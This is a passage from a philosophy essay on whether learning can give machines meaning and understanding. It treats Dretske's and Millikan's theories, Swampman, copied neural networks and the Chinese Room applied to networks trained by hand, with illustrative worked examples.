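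The engineer could also leave the numbers as they are and give the robot the rat's learning rule, with battery charge as the reward instead of food. The robot would start by pushing one time in five and learn from there. None of Dretske's four steps requires neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as holding that most states of AI systems are counterfeits, like forged banknotes, but notes that his account would apparently allow artificial systems real intentionality if they got the right history by learning. Dretske and Searle therefore agree about the calculator but may disagree about the learning robot.

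The four steps alone don't explain how anyone understands a language. Björn Brembs and colleagues (2002) trained sea slugs to make more biting movements by stimulating a nerve that normally carries signals about food. If learning of this general kind is enough for aboutness, some very simple animals have states that are about things. Perhaps they do, but a sea slug doesn't understand a story about a hamburger. The symbols in the room supposedly aren't about anything. Dretske's theory offers an account of how a state could be about food, but understanding a language must take a great many such states, connected in the right ways.

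### Vending machines and the power of meaning

Dretske most wanted to explain how the meaning of a belief can affect what a person does. Shawn Lockery and Stephen Stich illustrate the problem with Fred, who walks to the kitchen because he believes there is a drink there. If he had believed there was nothing to drink, he would have stayed where he was or looked elsewhere. Yet his legs move because electrical impulses reach his muscles, and the impulses would apparently do the same thing whatever they meant. Similarly, a soprano can shatter a glass by singing a high note, whatever the words she sings mean.

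Dretske used a vending machine to make the same point in *Minds, Machines, and Money*. A US quarter is 24.26 millimetres across and weighs 5.67 grams, and the machine responds to properties like these. It doesn't respond to the coin's being worth 25 cents, which depends on banks, laws and other people. If a belief's meaning likewise depends on its relations to things outside the head, that meaning might be as irrelevant to what we do as the coin's value is to the machine. *It Is What You Think* distinguishes this worry, that we have beliefs but what they are about doesn't affect what we do, from the older worry that something organised just like us might have no beliefs.

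His answer uses structuring causes. The value of quarters helps explain why people build machines that drop cans in exchange for discs of that size, though it doesn't explain why this coin made this machine drop a can. Similarly, C came to control the rat's pushing because C indicated food.

Ansgar Beckermann, a German philosopher who replied to Dretske in 1989, doubted that having a meaning can cause anything, in people or in machines. The objection is particularly serious for Dretske, who argued that calculators don't add because the meanings of their symbols make no difference to what they do. By the same argument, people don't add either if only the electrical and chemical properties of their neurons make a difference to what they do.

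Dretske can say that C's meaning made a difference during training, but this gives meaning a role only in the past. If the food disappears for good, C will go on causing pushes for a while, just as it would if the food were still there. Lynne Rudder Baker raised the related objection that the theory is circular. C gets its meaning by coming to control the pushing, so its meaning can't also explain why it came to do so. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, defends Dretske with the notion of a "standby function". One can also break the circle by pointing out that C indicated food before it had any job, and that this earlier fact explains why C came to control the pushing. But then C's job plays no part in the explanation, although only the job makes error possible.

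So Dretske shows that a state's relation to the world can shape an animal, but he hardly shows that the animal's beliefs cause its actions because of what they mean. The objection doesn't refute the learning claim, since a learned state could be about food even if being about food caused nothing. But it does weaken Dretske's contrast between the animal and the calculator. The meanings of numerals also helped shape the calculator, because its designers chose circuits that give the right answers. The remaining difference is that those meanings shaped the calculator through its designers' minds.

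### Errors, and when learning ends

Fodor asked why we should say that C means *food* when smelly cloths activate it too. Perhaps it means *food or smelly cloth*, in which case the rat was right about the empty flap and never makes mistakes. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins introduces the problem with what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, which holds that a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. But things other than cats sometimes cause the symbol for cats.

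In 1981 Dretske suggested that a learning period fixes what a symbol means. While a child is learning the word "fox", a teacher makes sure that she applies it only to foxes. If she applies it to a shaggy dog after she has learned it, she is making a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no moment at which a child stops practising a word and starts using it in earnest, so nobody can say when the learning period ends. He also argued that the child would have called a shaggy dog a fox if she had met one during her lessons, so what she learned matched foxes and shaggy dogs equally well.

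Biologists can sometimes say roughly when learning ends. Young barn owls fitted with prisms that shift everything they see by 23 degrees gradually adjust how they locate sounds, until their hearing agrees with their sight. Michael Brainard and Eric Knudsen (1998) found that owls lose most of this ability at about 200 days old. But Brooke Linkenhoker and Knudsen (2002) later got adult owls to adjust by shifting the view in small steps. So even this kind of learning has no sharp end point, and learning words surely has none either.

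Dretske's 1988 theory handles this better because it doesn't need the learning to end or to be free of errors. If someone had put the smelly cloth on an empty flap during training, the rat would have pushed, got nothing and become less likely to push next time. So cloths would have weakened the link, while only food strengthened it. This is a good reason to say that C means *food* and not *food or smelly cloth*, and it also applies to cloths the rat never encountered.

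The answer doesn't work for everything that resembles food. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby (1950) found that hungry rats learned to run to a saccharin solution, which is sweet but has no food value. If saccharin would have strengthened the link just as sugar did, we can't tell from the training whether C means *food* or *something sweet*. Dretske suggested elsewhere that a creature that can learn many cues for the same thing, such as a smell, a light and a sound, must be representing the thing and not the cues. This rules out the cues as what C means, but it doesn't rule out sweetness, because all three cues could have led to saccharin.

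Fodor preferred a theory in which meaning doesn't depend on history. According to him, C means *food* if cloths activate it only because food does, and food would still activate it if cloths didn't. But food and cloths both activate C through their smell, so it is hard to see why one connection should depend on the other.

Godfrey-Smith argued in *Indication and adaptation* (1992) that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. One reason for concern is that the rat's C would be much less reliable if food were behind only one flap in 20. Out of 2,000 flaps, 100 would have food, and C would be active at 95 of those. It would also be active at 95 of the 1,900 empty flaps, so food would be present only half the time C was active. Dretske's definition is stricter than the example, since it requires that in the animal's normal surroundings C never occurs without the condition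 it indicates. Few brain states are likely to be that reliable.

A state can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rabbit has a state that is active 100 times in its life, and that a hawk is there on only ten of them. Diving for cover uses one unit of energy, and failing to dive when there is a hawk loses the rabbit 100. If the rabbit dives every time, it uses 100 units and avoids losing 1,000, so the state is well worth having despite 90 false alarms. The state seems to mean *hawk* if its job comes from its usefulness, but at most *there might be a hawk* if its job comes from what it indicates.

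### Evolution instead of learning

A rabbit killed by a hawk can't learn from the attack, so much of the link between rabbits' inner states and hawks must come from evolution. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that natural selection can give a state a function and a meaning without any learning by the individual. Her approach focuses on how a signal is used after an animal produces it. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau explains this approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The leopard call makes the monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the call the producer and the monkey that responds the consumer. The eagle call means that there is an eagle because looking up helps the consumer to survive only when there is one.

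This explains false alarms without requiring a reliable signal. A call that is usually wrong can still mean *eagle*, as long as the benefits came from the times when there was an eagle. The same account applies to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets make them swim north and downwards, away from surface water, where the oxygen can kill them. Millikan says that the magnets represent the direction of water with little oxygen, rather than just magnetic north, because the bacterium needs to get there. On this view, a bacterium that a bar magnet steers the wrong way has made a mistake.

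Dretske accepted that evolution gives inner states functions, but denied that having a function is enough to make a state a belief. Some moths fold their wings and drop when they hear the calls of a hunting bat. They do this because of genes inherited from ancestors whose ears detected bats. If all the bats disappeared tomorrow, a newly hatched moth would still drop when it heard a similar sound. So what the sound indicates in this moth's own life doesn't explain why it drops. Dretske thought a belief has to guide behaviour because of what it has indicated in the individual animal's life.

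This is a good reason to distinguish a reflex from something learned, but it doesn't show that the moth's state is about nothing. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill to get food, and also at a red-tipped stick. It seems natural to say that the chick is mistaken about the stick, although it hasn't had time to learn anything. In many animals, evolution and learning both shape such responses. Young vervets give the eagle call for harmless birds, and sometimes even for a falling leaf, but they become more accurate as they grow up.

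If Millikan is right, inner states can get their meaning from evolution, so individual learning isn't necessary. Learning could still be a source of meaning, since she thinks it can give states new functions too. Her theory doesn't support the biological requirement either, because her account of selection doesn't require that what is selected be alive. Engineers can, for example, copy programs with small changes and keep the ones that work best.

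### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett agreed that an inner state's job matters to its meaning but denied that jobs ever produce original intentionality. His example from 1987 is a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. When it accepts a coin, it enters a state Dennett calls Q, which we would describe as meaning that it has received a quarter. If it accepts a metal slug of the right size, it has made a mistake.

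Now someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is the same size and weight as a US quarter. The new owners choose it because it accepts quarter-balboas. Q now means that the machine has received a quarter-balboa, so entering Q in response to a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that what Q meant while the machine was at sea depends only on what people intended to use the machine for. He thinks our intentionality is derived too, because natural selection built us for certain purposes. Where those purposes fit two interpretations equally well, he thinks no further fact makes one of them correct.

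Dretske would say that appealing to the purposes of a machine's owners is making candy out of candy. The owners have purposes because they already have thoughts, and a theory of thought must explain those thoughts too. Dennett can reply that natural selection doesn't think and can produce purposes without having any, so the chain of derivation doesn't have to end with another interpreter. But if our intentionality derives from something that has none, "derived" no longer means what it meant when Searle applied it to the shopping list, because our thoughts don't need a reader to give them meaning. Searle could call this original intentionality, and Dretske and Millikan could describe it as what they were trying to explain.

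The more troubling part of Dennett's example is that the meaning can change without a definite moment of change. The same is true of the rat. If it moves to a laboratory where the smell goes with water instead of food, C will gradually come to control drinking, and we can't name the push at which its meaning changed. But many facts about meaning are like this. "Silly" once meant something like "blessed", and nobody can say on which day it started to mean "foolish", but it certainly means that now. So vague cases don't show that C never had a meaning.

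### Swampman

All history-based theories have a consequence that many people find incredible. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described it in a lecture published in 1987. He imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

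Davidson thought that Swampman can't *recognise* anyone, because he has never met anyone. He can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he didn't learn the word from houses or from people who talked about them. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds he makes, or have any thoughts. Millikan had described an accidental double three years earlier and reached the same conclusion.

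Dretske accepted it too. In the mid-1990s he imagined lightning striking a scrapyard and producing a duplicate of his old Toyota, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move. He argued that the gauge isn't broken, even though we want to say it is, because nobody designed or installed it to measure fuel, so it has no job to fail at. He concluded that our confidence that Swampman has thoughts is just as misplaced. The comparison is clever but not entirely convincing, because a fuel gauge gets its job from us and a mind may not. A duplicate heart that appeared by chance would still pump blood, even if pumping blood wasn't strictly its function.

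Other defenders of history-based theories don't think Swampman matters much. Papineau has compared their theory to the discovery that water is H2O. We can imagine a different liquid that looks and tastes like water, but this doesn't refute the chemistry, because the chemists were explaining the water that exists. Similarly, every actual creature with beliefs has a history, and a theory that explains their beliefs doesn't have to cover a creature that will never exist. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how meaning arose on Earth. It is less helpful here, because the learning requirement is a claim about what *could* understand.

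*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries to explain the intuition away. We sensibly judge that something that looks and sounds like a duck is a duck, because in our world anything else is extremely unlikely to look and sound like one. In Swampman's case the unlikely has happened, so our usual evidence no longer counts for much. The intuition also weakens if Swampman appears on another planet whose inhabitants speak a language with a different syntax or have no culture at all. It is then harder to say what his noises mean.

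Suppose, though, that Swampman appears where Davidson was. If a friend tells him the kitchen is on fire, he runs for water, phones the fire brigade and later explains why he didn't pour water on the burning oil. It is hard to see what he fails to understand about fires. Searle would presumably agree, given his remark about molecule-for-molecule duplicates. Fodor also objected to history-based theories because they deny that Swampman has thoughts.

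Some thoughts do seem to depend on the thinker's past. When Davidson remembers his mother, he is thinking of a particular woman with whom Swampman has never had contact. If she had an identical twin whom neither of them had met, nothing about Swampman would make his thought a thought about the mother rather than the twin. So history may be necessary for thinking about particular people and things, even if it is not necessary for knowing what "fire" means.

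Swampman would also start to learn at once, and defenders of Dretske might say that he soon acquires meanings. How soon depends on whether learning must create a link to give it a job, or only has to maintain it. When Swampman reaches for a cup of coffee and gets one, the reward strengthens a link that was already strong. Under the rat's learning rule, a reward raises a link at 95% by only half a percentage point. If maintaining a link is enough, Swampman could have many meanings within hours. If learning must create the link, most of his words might never mean anything, however long he lived among us. This second result seems absurd, which suggests that Dretske should let rewards give a link its job by maintaining it as well as by creating it.

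### Copied networks and lucky ones

Exact copies of people are imaginary, but a trained network can be copied as an ordinary computer file. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise US quarters from a camera. Whenever its output is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds. The engineers then copy the weights to a second machine, which has never received a picture of a coin. Given the same picture, the two machines always produce the same output.

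If training can give a model states that are about quarters, a copy of that model presumably has them too. Unlike Swampman, who matches the original person by coincidence, the copy has the weights it does because the original model's states indicated quarters and training kept what worked. Millikan can easily allow this, since animals also inherit functions from their ancestors through a kind of copying.

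Dretske has more difficulty. His reasoning about the moth seems to imply that the copy has no beliefs about quarters, because the events that explain its behavior happened to another system. But for networks the distinction between the original and the copy hardly makes sense. Engineers often train a network on many processors, each with its own copy of the weights and its own share of the examples, and repeatedly combine the changes, so no single processor handles all the examples. When training ends, they save the weights to a disk and load them again when needed. If only the machine that did the learning could understand, a trained network might lose its understanding when someone switched it off and loaded it elsewhere. It seems better to say that the pattern of weights did the learning, and that pattern survives copying. Something similar is true of people, who keep memories for years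 although the brain replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks.

A network that got the same weights as a trained one by chance would be the equivalent of Swampman. Even with only ten weights, each taking one of 256 values, the chance of matching a given set would be about one in 1.2 trillion trillion. With billions of weights, a match will never happen, but it is possible in principle. The lucky network would sort coins exactly as well as the trained one. If someone mixed up the two disks, examining the files could not show which was which, because both would contain the same string of numbers.

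Some real networks fall between training and luck. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) took a large image-recognition network with random weights and, without changing the weights, searched for a set of connections to keep. They found a smaller network inside it that recognised images about as well as a standard trained network. Its weights were random, but the search kept its connections because they helped it recognise images. On a history-based theory, this selection counts as the right kind of past, since selection can give a part its function even if the part arose by chance, as mutations do in evolution.

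The lucky network has no such past, and Dennett's Panama example shows what difference this makes. Suppose the camera is too poor to distinguish US quarters from quarter-balboas of the same size. We can point to the coins in the trained network's training to settle which of the two it recognises, but nothing comparable settles the question for the lucky network. The lucky network's past makes no difference, however, to whether it can tell a quarter from a dime, and it would make no difference to whether a lucky network could answer questions about stories. If understanding consists in abilities like these, the trained network and its lucky twin either both understand or both fail to. This is compatible with the learning claim but not with the learning requirement, whose defenders have to find something the trained network understands and its twin doesn't, beyond which particular things their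 states are about.

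## Searle's answer that a learned program is still a program

Engineers can print a trained network's weights on paper and give them to the man in the room. These numbers replace the old rule book, and they come with instructions in English for turning Chinese characters into numbers, multiplying and adding them, and turning the results back into characters. If the network makes random choices, he rolls dice. The weights came from training, so a defender of the learning claim can't object that someone wrote the rules by hand. The man can follow all of these instructions and still not know which character means hamburger.

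The defender could reply that the learning was over before the man got the list. So the strongest form of the objection has him do the learning as well:

1. A trained network's answers depend only on its input, its weights and some fixed arithmetic.
2. A person can do this arithmetic by hand without knowing what any of the numbers have to do with Chinese.
3. He would then give the network's answers but understand no Chinese.
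4. The rule that changes the weights during training is also arithmetic, so he can carry out the training too.
5. He would still understand no Chinese at the end.
6. Therefore neither running a learned program nor carrying out the learning is enough for understanding.

Most critics accept the first five steps. The last one is harder to accept because it is no longer just about the man.

### One update by hand

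As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network is a single artificial neuron with two inputs. The people outside hand in the story about the burned hamburger and ask whether the customer ate it. Following his instructions, the man counts how often two Chinese characters appear. One appears once and the other twice, so his inputs are 1 and 2. The weights on his list are 0.4 and 0.3. He multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0.

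If the total is closer to 1 than to 0, he hands out a character that, unknown to him, means "yes". Otherwise he hands out one that means "no". This time he hands out "yes", which is wrong, so the people outside send back a slip with 0 on it, the total he should have reached.

He now applies the learning rule. He subtracts his total from the number on the slip and gets −1. For each weight, he multiplies this error by the input and by 0.1, which keeps the changes small, and adds the result to the old weight.

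| | Input | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First character | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 × −1 × 1 = −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second character | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × −1 × 2 = −0.2 | 0.1 |

If the same story comes in again, his total will be 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, which is half as far from 0 as before. One more correction would bring it down to 0.25, and he would hand out "no".

A useful network has many layers of these neurons. Working out how much each weight contributed to an error takes many more steps, but each step is still arithmetic. If the network had a billion weights and the man did one multiplication a second, he would need more than 30 years to produce a single output. If he kept going long enough, people outside the room would see the answers improve. He wouldn't know that they had improved, or even that the slips were corrections.

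Throughout the training, the man in the room follows the same English instructions and changes only the numbers on his paper. We can therefore describe the whole process as one fixed program working on changing data, so Searle didn't need a separate argument about learning.

### What Searle wrote about neural networks

Searle wrote in 1980 that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). That includes programs that change their own numbers. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) explicitly applied the argument to neural networks. Having the man in the room use printed weights and work through the learning rule by hand extends what Searle wrote, but seems faithful to it. Imagining himself in the room, Searle said there was "no way that I can learn the meanings of any of the symbols".

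Supporters of neural networks thought it important that a network's many parts work at the same time, as neurons do. Searle replied that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute anything that a parallel machine can. Researchers in 1990 usually ran their networks on ordinary serial computers. A man doing the sums one by one can therefore compute the same function as the network. Searle argued that if computing this function doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it wouldn't by itself make the network understand Chinese either.

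This is correct, but two systems can compute the same function and differ in other ways. Searle has to accept this, because he thinks that the man and a native speaker give the same answers although only the native speaker understands. So the equivalence of serial and parallel machines doesn't rule out that a network has something the man at his desk lacks.

### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied to Searle in the same issue of *Scientific American*. The Churchlands, both philosophers, agreed with him that the room understands no Chinese, and they thought that machines running hand-written rules were unlikely ever to think. But they rejected his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Researchers in traditional AI were betting that the right syntax, properly connected to inputs and outputs, *would* be sufficient, so Searle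 couldn't assume the opposite without begging the question. The Chinese Room makes the premise tempting, but they argued that a similar story could make a false premise tempting too:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

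The Churchlands imagine a critic making this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this should produce electromagnetic waves, and therefore light, but the room stays dark. We now know that the third premise is false. As Pinker noted when he used the example, the magnet does produce waves, but it moves too slowly for anyone to see them. According to the Churchlands, it would have to move about a thousand trillion times faster. At one pump a second, each wave would be about 300,000 kilometres long.

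Searle's article offers a partial answer. He warns against thinking of syntax as a physical phenomenon that, like electromagnetic radiation, might have undiscovered powers. Symbols are abstract, he says, so they have no physical powers to discover. This is a fair point about a program on paper, but Chalmers's recipe parody applies to a program that a man or a machine is running.

The comparison has a different weakness. Maxwell had good evidence for his theory, since his equations predicted waves that travel at close to the measured speed of light. Nobody has derived a comparable prediction about understanding from a theory of computation. The luminous room therefore gives us a reason to distrust the impression that nothing in the Chinese Room understands, but no reason to think something does. The Churchlands would have accepted this, since they thought only further research could settle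 the question.

### Patterns instead of symbols

The Churchlands expected more from networks that resemble the brain. The retina sends almost a million signals to the next stage of the visual system at the same time. A neuron's rate of firing varies continuously, and many pathways run back from later stages to earlier ones. In the simple three-layer network they describe, weighted connections carry a pattern of activity from the first layer to the second, where each neuron adds up what it receives. This produces a new pattern, which the connections to the third layer transform again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Churchlands see the brain as a "vector transformer" (a vector is a list of numbers), not a system that manipulates symbols according to syntactic rules.

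Searle's argument still applies to the network, because the man can transform vectors by following rules for multiplication and addition. His rules are now about numbers like 0.4, which may not stand for anything in particular, whereas the rules in Schank's program were about symbols that stood for customers and restaurants.

David Chalmers developed this idea in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992). In a traditional program, the items the computer manipulates are also the ones that are supposed to have meaning. In many networks, the computer manipulates single numbers, but any meaning belongs to patterns of many numbers. For example, the pattern for "hamburger" might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, the pattern for "sandwich" 0.8, 0.9, 0.1, and the pattern for "taxi" 0.1, 0.1, 0.9. (Real patterns are much longer.) The first two are very similar, which could help the network treat hamburgers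 and sandwiches alike, but a man who multiplies one number at a time might never notice the similarity.

The philosopher Andy Clark reached a similar conclusion in *Microcognition*. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, at least if knowing involves understanding. But he thought the important feature of brains is their "variable and flexible substructures", which neural networks can have but hand-written rules lack. He called his view microfunctionalism, meaning functionalism applied at roughly the level of a neural network's parts.

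Chalmers and Clark give Searle's critics a better place to look for meaning than the single symbol, though they may not find it there. The three patterns above would fit three towns just as well, two close together and one far away, so something else has to make them about food and taxis. Searle would add that a pattern of meaningless numbers is still only a formal pattern.

### The Chinese gym

In his more direct answer, Searle replaces the room with a gym full of men who speak only English. Each man does the job of a node or connection in the network. With the right adjustments, the gym gives correct answers in Chinese. None of the men knows any Chinese, and Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean either. Ned Block had described a similar case in 1978, in which the people of China telephone one another in the same pattern as the neurons in someone's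 brain fire.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who accused Searle of a simulation fallacy, thinks the gym makes another of Searle's mistakes more obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland accepts that none of the players understands Chinese but denies that we can infer anything about the whole from this. A house has a front door even though none of its bricks does. The Churchlands similarly point out that no neuron in an English speaker's head understands English. These examples show that Searle's inference is invalid, though his conclusion could still be true.

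The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a hall the size of India could contain an understanding that none of the people in it had. Most of us probably share his reaction, but Cole's conscious neurons would find it just as implausible that together they make up someone who understands English.

Searle's best reply to the systems reply was that the man could memorise everything and so contain the whole system. The gym also rules out this reply, because no man in it contains the whole system. Searle relies instead on the claim that one man alone could compute anything the gym computes.

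Suppose each man in the gym keeps a few connection weights on a card and updates them using the learning rule. After some months the gym answers questions about hamburgers correctly, although none of the men has learned anything about hamburgers or Chinese. It seems natural to say that the gym has learned to answer. Searle could reply that only its answers have improved and that it has learned nothing about their meaning. He may be right, but the men's ignorance is no evidence for this, since they would be just as ignorant if the gym did understand.

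The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features, just as a brain has features that its neurons lack. Searle conceded that this was "of course, a possibility", but said that it had nothing to do with computation. This reply is consistent with his view of programs. Defenders of the learning claim can accept that view and still hold that a gym that had learned might understand, perhaps because of how its members affected one another.

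### Could the man learn Chinese?

The man has so far learned nothing about Chinese, but Tim Crane thinks he soon would if he left the room and acted among Chinese people. Crane agrees with Searle that a man or a room cut off from the world can't understand Chinese, but thinks meaning might "begin to get a foothold" once the outside world has some effect on the room. He admits this concedes that thinking can't be just symbol manipulation. That is a serious concession for a defender of strong AI, but not for a defender of the learning claim, because a system that learns from the world has more than a program.

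Another proposal is that a suitable program could teach its operator a language without letting her out of the room. The program might make her sort the words of a book by the words that appear beside them, until she noticed that one group always came just before or after a quotation. She might guess that these words meant something like "said". If this worked, Searle would be wrong that nobody could learn anything about meaning by handling the symbols. But it wouldn't save strong AI, since a less curious operator could carry out the same steps and notice nothing. The successful operator would have learned by using her human mind to think about the results, which was not one of her instructions.

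### Helen Keller

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began spelling words into her hand. Keller learned to copy the finger movements but later wrote that she hadn't known they were words. After several weeks, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a stream of water and spelled w-a-t-e-r into the other. Keller then realised that the movements were a name for what she was feeling, and that everything had a name.

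In *How Helen Keller Used Syntactic Semantics to Escape from a Chinese Room* (2006), the computer scientist William Rapaport argues that a computer could come to understand language as Keller did. Before her breakthrough, Keller was rather like Searle's man, since she reproduced symbols correctly without knowing what they were for. Discovering that things have names let her separate words, objects and the relation of naming in her mind. Rapaport thinks a computer could do this too, with a program that stores knowledge as a network of linked items.

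The argument rests on a theory that Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, sets out in three parts:

1. We have direct access only to what represents things inside us. When Keller feels water, some of her neurons fire.
2. The word and the thing it names therefore both have representatives inside the same system. A link between them is a relation among internal items, which Rapaport counts as syntax.
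3. We understand one set of items by linking it to another set that we already understand. This can't go on forever, so we must understand some items just by how they relate to one another.

If the theory is right, syntax is sufficient for the only kind of semantics that anybody has.

The philosopher Jason Ford objected in 2010 that Keller was never in a Chinese Room. She could connect the spelling with the feel of the water, but Searle's man has no chance to connect a character with any experience of what it stands for. Keller's life supports Ford, because she already had things to communicate about before Sullivan arrived. She wrote that after her illness she still made a sound for "water", a word she had learned as a baby, and she had invented dozens of signs of her own.

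Rapaport replies that he never meant the man to have only Chinese characters. The room must also receive sights, smells and other sensations, as in the robot reply. He agrees with Ford that a man who had meaningful experiences, and could associate them with the accompanying characters, could learn Chinese. They therefore disagree much less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ford thinks the experiences must already have meaning before a program does anything with them, whereas Rapaport thinks they enter the system as uninterpreted marks and get their meaning from their links with other marks. In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) still defends this theory, now against Cem Bozşahin.

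Rapaport's second step is the weakest. If a word and the feel of water both have representatives in Keller's brain, the link between them is certainly internal. But one of them may represent water because of its connection with actual water, which isn't internal. Rapaport says that outside things presumably cause our internal concepts, but he doesn't count this causal link as part of the meaning we have access to. On most history-based theories, it would be an essential part.

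Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, doubts that causal links would help a purely syntactic computer either. Even at the pump, Helen Keller could have taken w-a-t-e-r to mean *wet*, *cold* or *hold out your hand*. He argues that a learner must intend to refer to one particular thing to choose among the possible causes of a symbol. A computer whose symbols start out meaningless can't have that intention, so it could never acquire meaning. He concludes that if the mind were just a computer, some meaning would have to be built in from the start.

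This would be a powerful argument against the learning claim if nothing but an intention could select one meaning over another. Dretske's theory was meant to show that learning can do this instead. The rat's rewards could favour *food* over *food or smelly cloth*, even though the rat had no prior intention to refer to anything. This makes it doubtful that every system must already have meaningful states before it can acquire any.

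### Who or what did the learning?

The strength of the argument from training the network by hand depends on what was supposed to learn Chinese: the man, the whole running system, or the network considered as something with a history.

If the man was supposed to learn Chinese, Searle is right. The man carried out every step of the training and still knows no Chinese, so carrying out a learning procedure, or running the program it produces, doesn't guarantee that the person doing it will understand. But defenders of the learning claim can accept this. A clerk can mark French tests with an answer key for years without learning French, and that doesn't show that the students haven't learned any.

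If the learner was the whole running system, including the weights and the paper, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the learner understands nothing. Cole imagines one program that answers some questions in Chinese and others in Korean. The Chinese answers express different memories and opinions from the Korean ones, and each set includes denials of knowing the other language. The man could produce both sets by working from two lists of weights, and he would notice no difference whether there were two minds, one or none. Rapaport compares Searle's reasoning to sticking a pin into someone else, feeling nothing, and concluding that the other person feels no pain. To conclude that the system understands nothing, Searle has to assume that any understanding produced by the man's work would be the man's own. But the system's improved answers don't prove that it does understand.

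The third possibility is that learning matters because of the history it gives the network. The single neuron's only contact with hamburgers was through people who had read a story and sent in slips, so even a supporter of history-based theories might deny that its weights were about hamburgers. But suppose the man does the arithmetic for the robot rat that learns by recharging its battery. On Dretske's theory, the training could still give one of the robot's inner states a function of its own. The man wouldn't know what that state indicated, but a living rat's neurons don't know what its inner states indicate either.

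Searle's conclusion that no program is sufficient by itself is compatible with this version of the learning claim. A trained network and one that got the same weights by chance run the same program, but only the trained network has been shaped by the things it responds to. To refute the claim, Searle would have to show that such a history can't give a state meaning unless whoever does the arithmetic is aware of that meaning. His thought experiment shows only that the man in the room is unaware of it.

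## What children and learning robots show

The man who trains a network by hand receives only slips of paper, whereas a child learns about hamburgers by seeing, holding and eating them while other people talk. Perhaps learning leads to understanding only when it resembles the child's. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed programming a machine with a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter could change it and try again, much as evolution does but faster.

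Turing proposed teaching a child machine mainly to save work. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job by hand in fifty years if they discarded nothing. His proposal doesn't imply that an adult machine programmed by hand would understand less than one that had been taught.

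Turing had already taught a simple child machine a few things by reward and punishment, though he didn't consider the experiment a success. Teaching by reward and punishment alone would be far too slow, because each one gives the pupil at most one piece of information, so the teacher would also need some kind of language. Turing didn't think the machine needed legs or eyes, since Helen Keller had managed without sight or hearing. But he also suggested giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them.

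Anything that improves through experience is learning, including the gel that played Pong. Developmental learning also requires that the learner go through stages, have a body it can act with, and live among people who respond to it. Children learn language this way, but it doesn't follow that anything else would have to.

### Mandarin for American babies

Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at hearing differences that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse this decline. They recruited 32 nine-month-olds who heard only English at home. Half of them attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks, in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with toys, often looking them in the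 eye and using their names. The other half had the same sessions in English. Each baby in the Mandarin group heard about 33,000 syllables on average.

The researchers then played a Mandarin syllable repeatedly, sometimes switching to another that English speakers find hard to distinguish from it. A baby who turned its head at the switch saw a mechanical toy, such as a bear pounding a drum. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%; guessing would give 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American babies did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. These results come from only 21 babies, because 11 of the original 32 did not finish.

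Another 32 babies got the same speakers and materials on DVD, half with video and half with sound only. They learned nothing measurable. The voices on the DVDs were human, but there was no person who could respond to the baby. So Kuhl didn't quite describe her finding when she said, in the University of Washington's announcement, that babies can pick up these sounds "only if the language is produced by a human".

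Babies can learn some other things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes babies who became better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds who became sensitive to foreign rhythms by hearing a CD at home. Speech may therefore be a special case.

Kuhl's experiment also provides no evidence about meaning. A baby can tell two Mandarin consonants apart by their sounds without knowing what any word means, just as Searle's man can tell two characters apart by their shapes without knowing what they mean.

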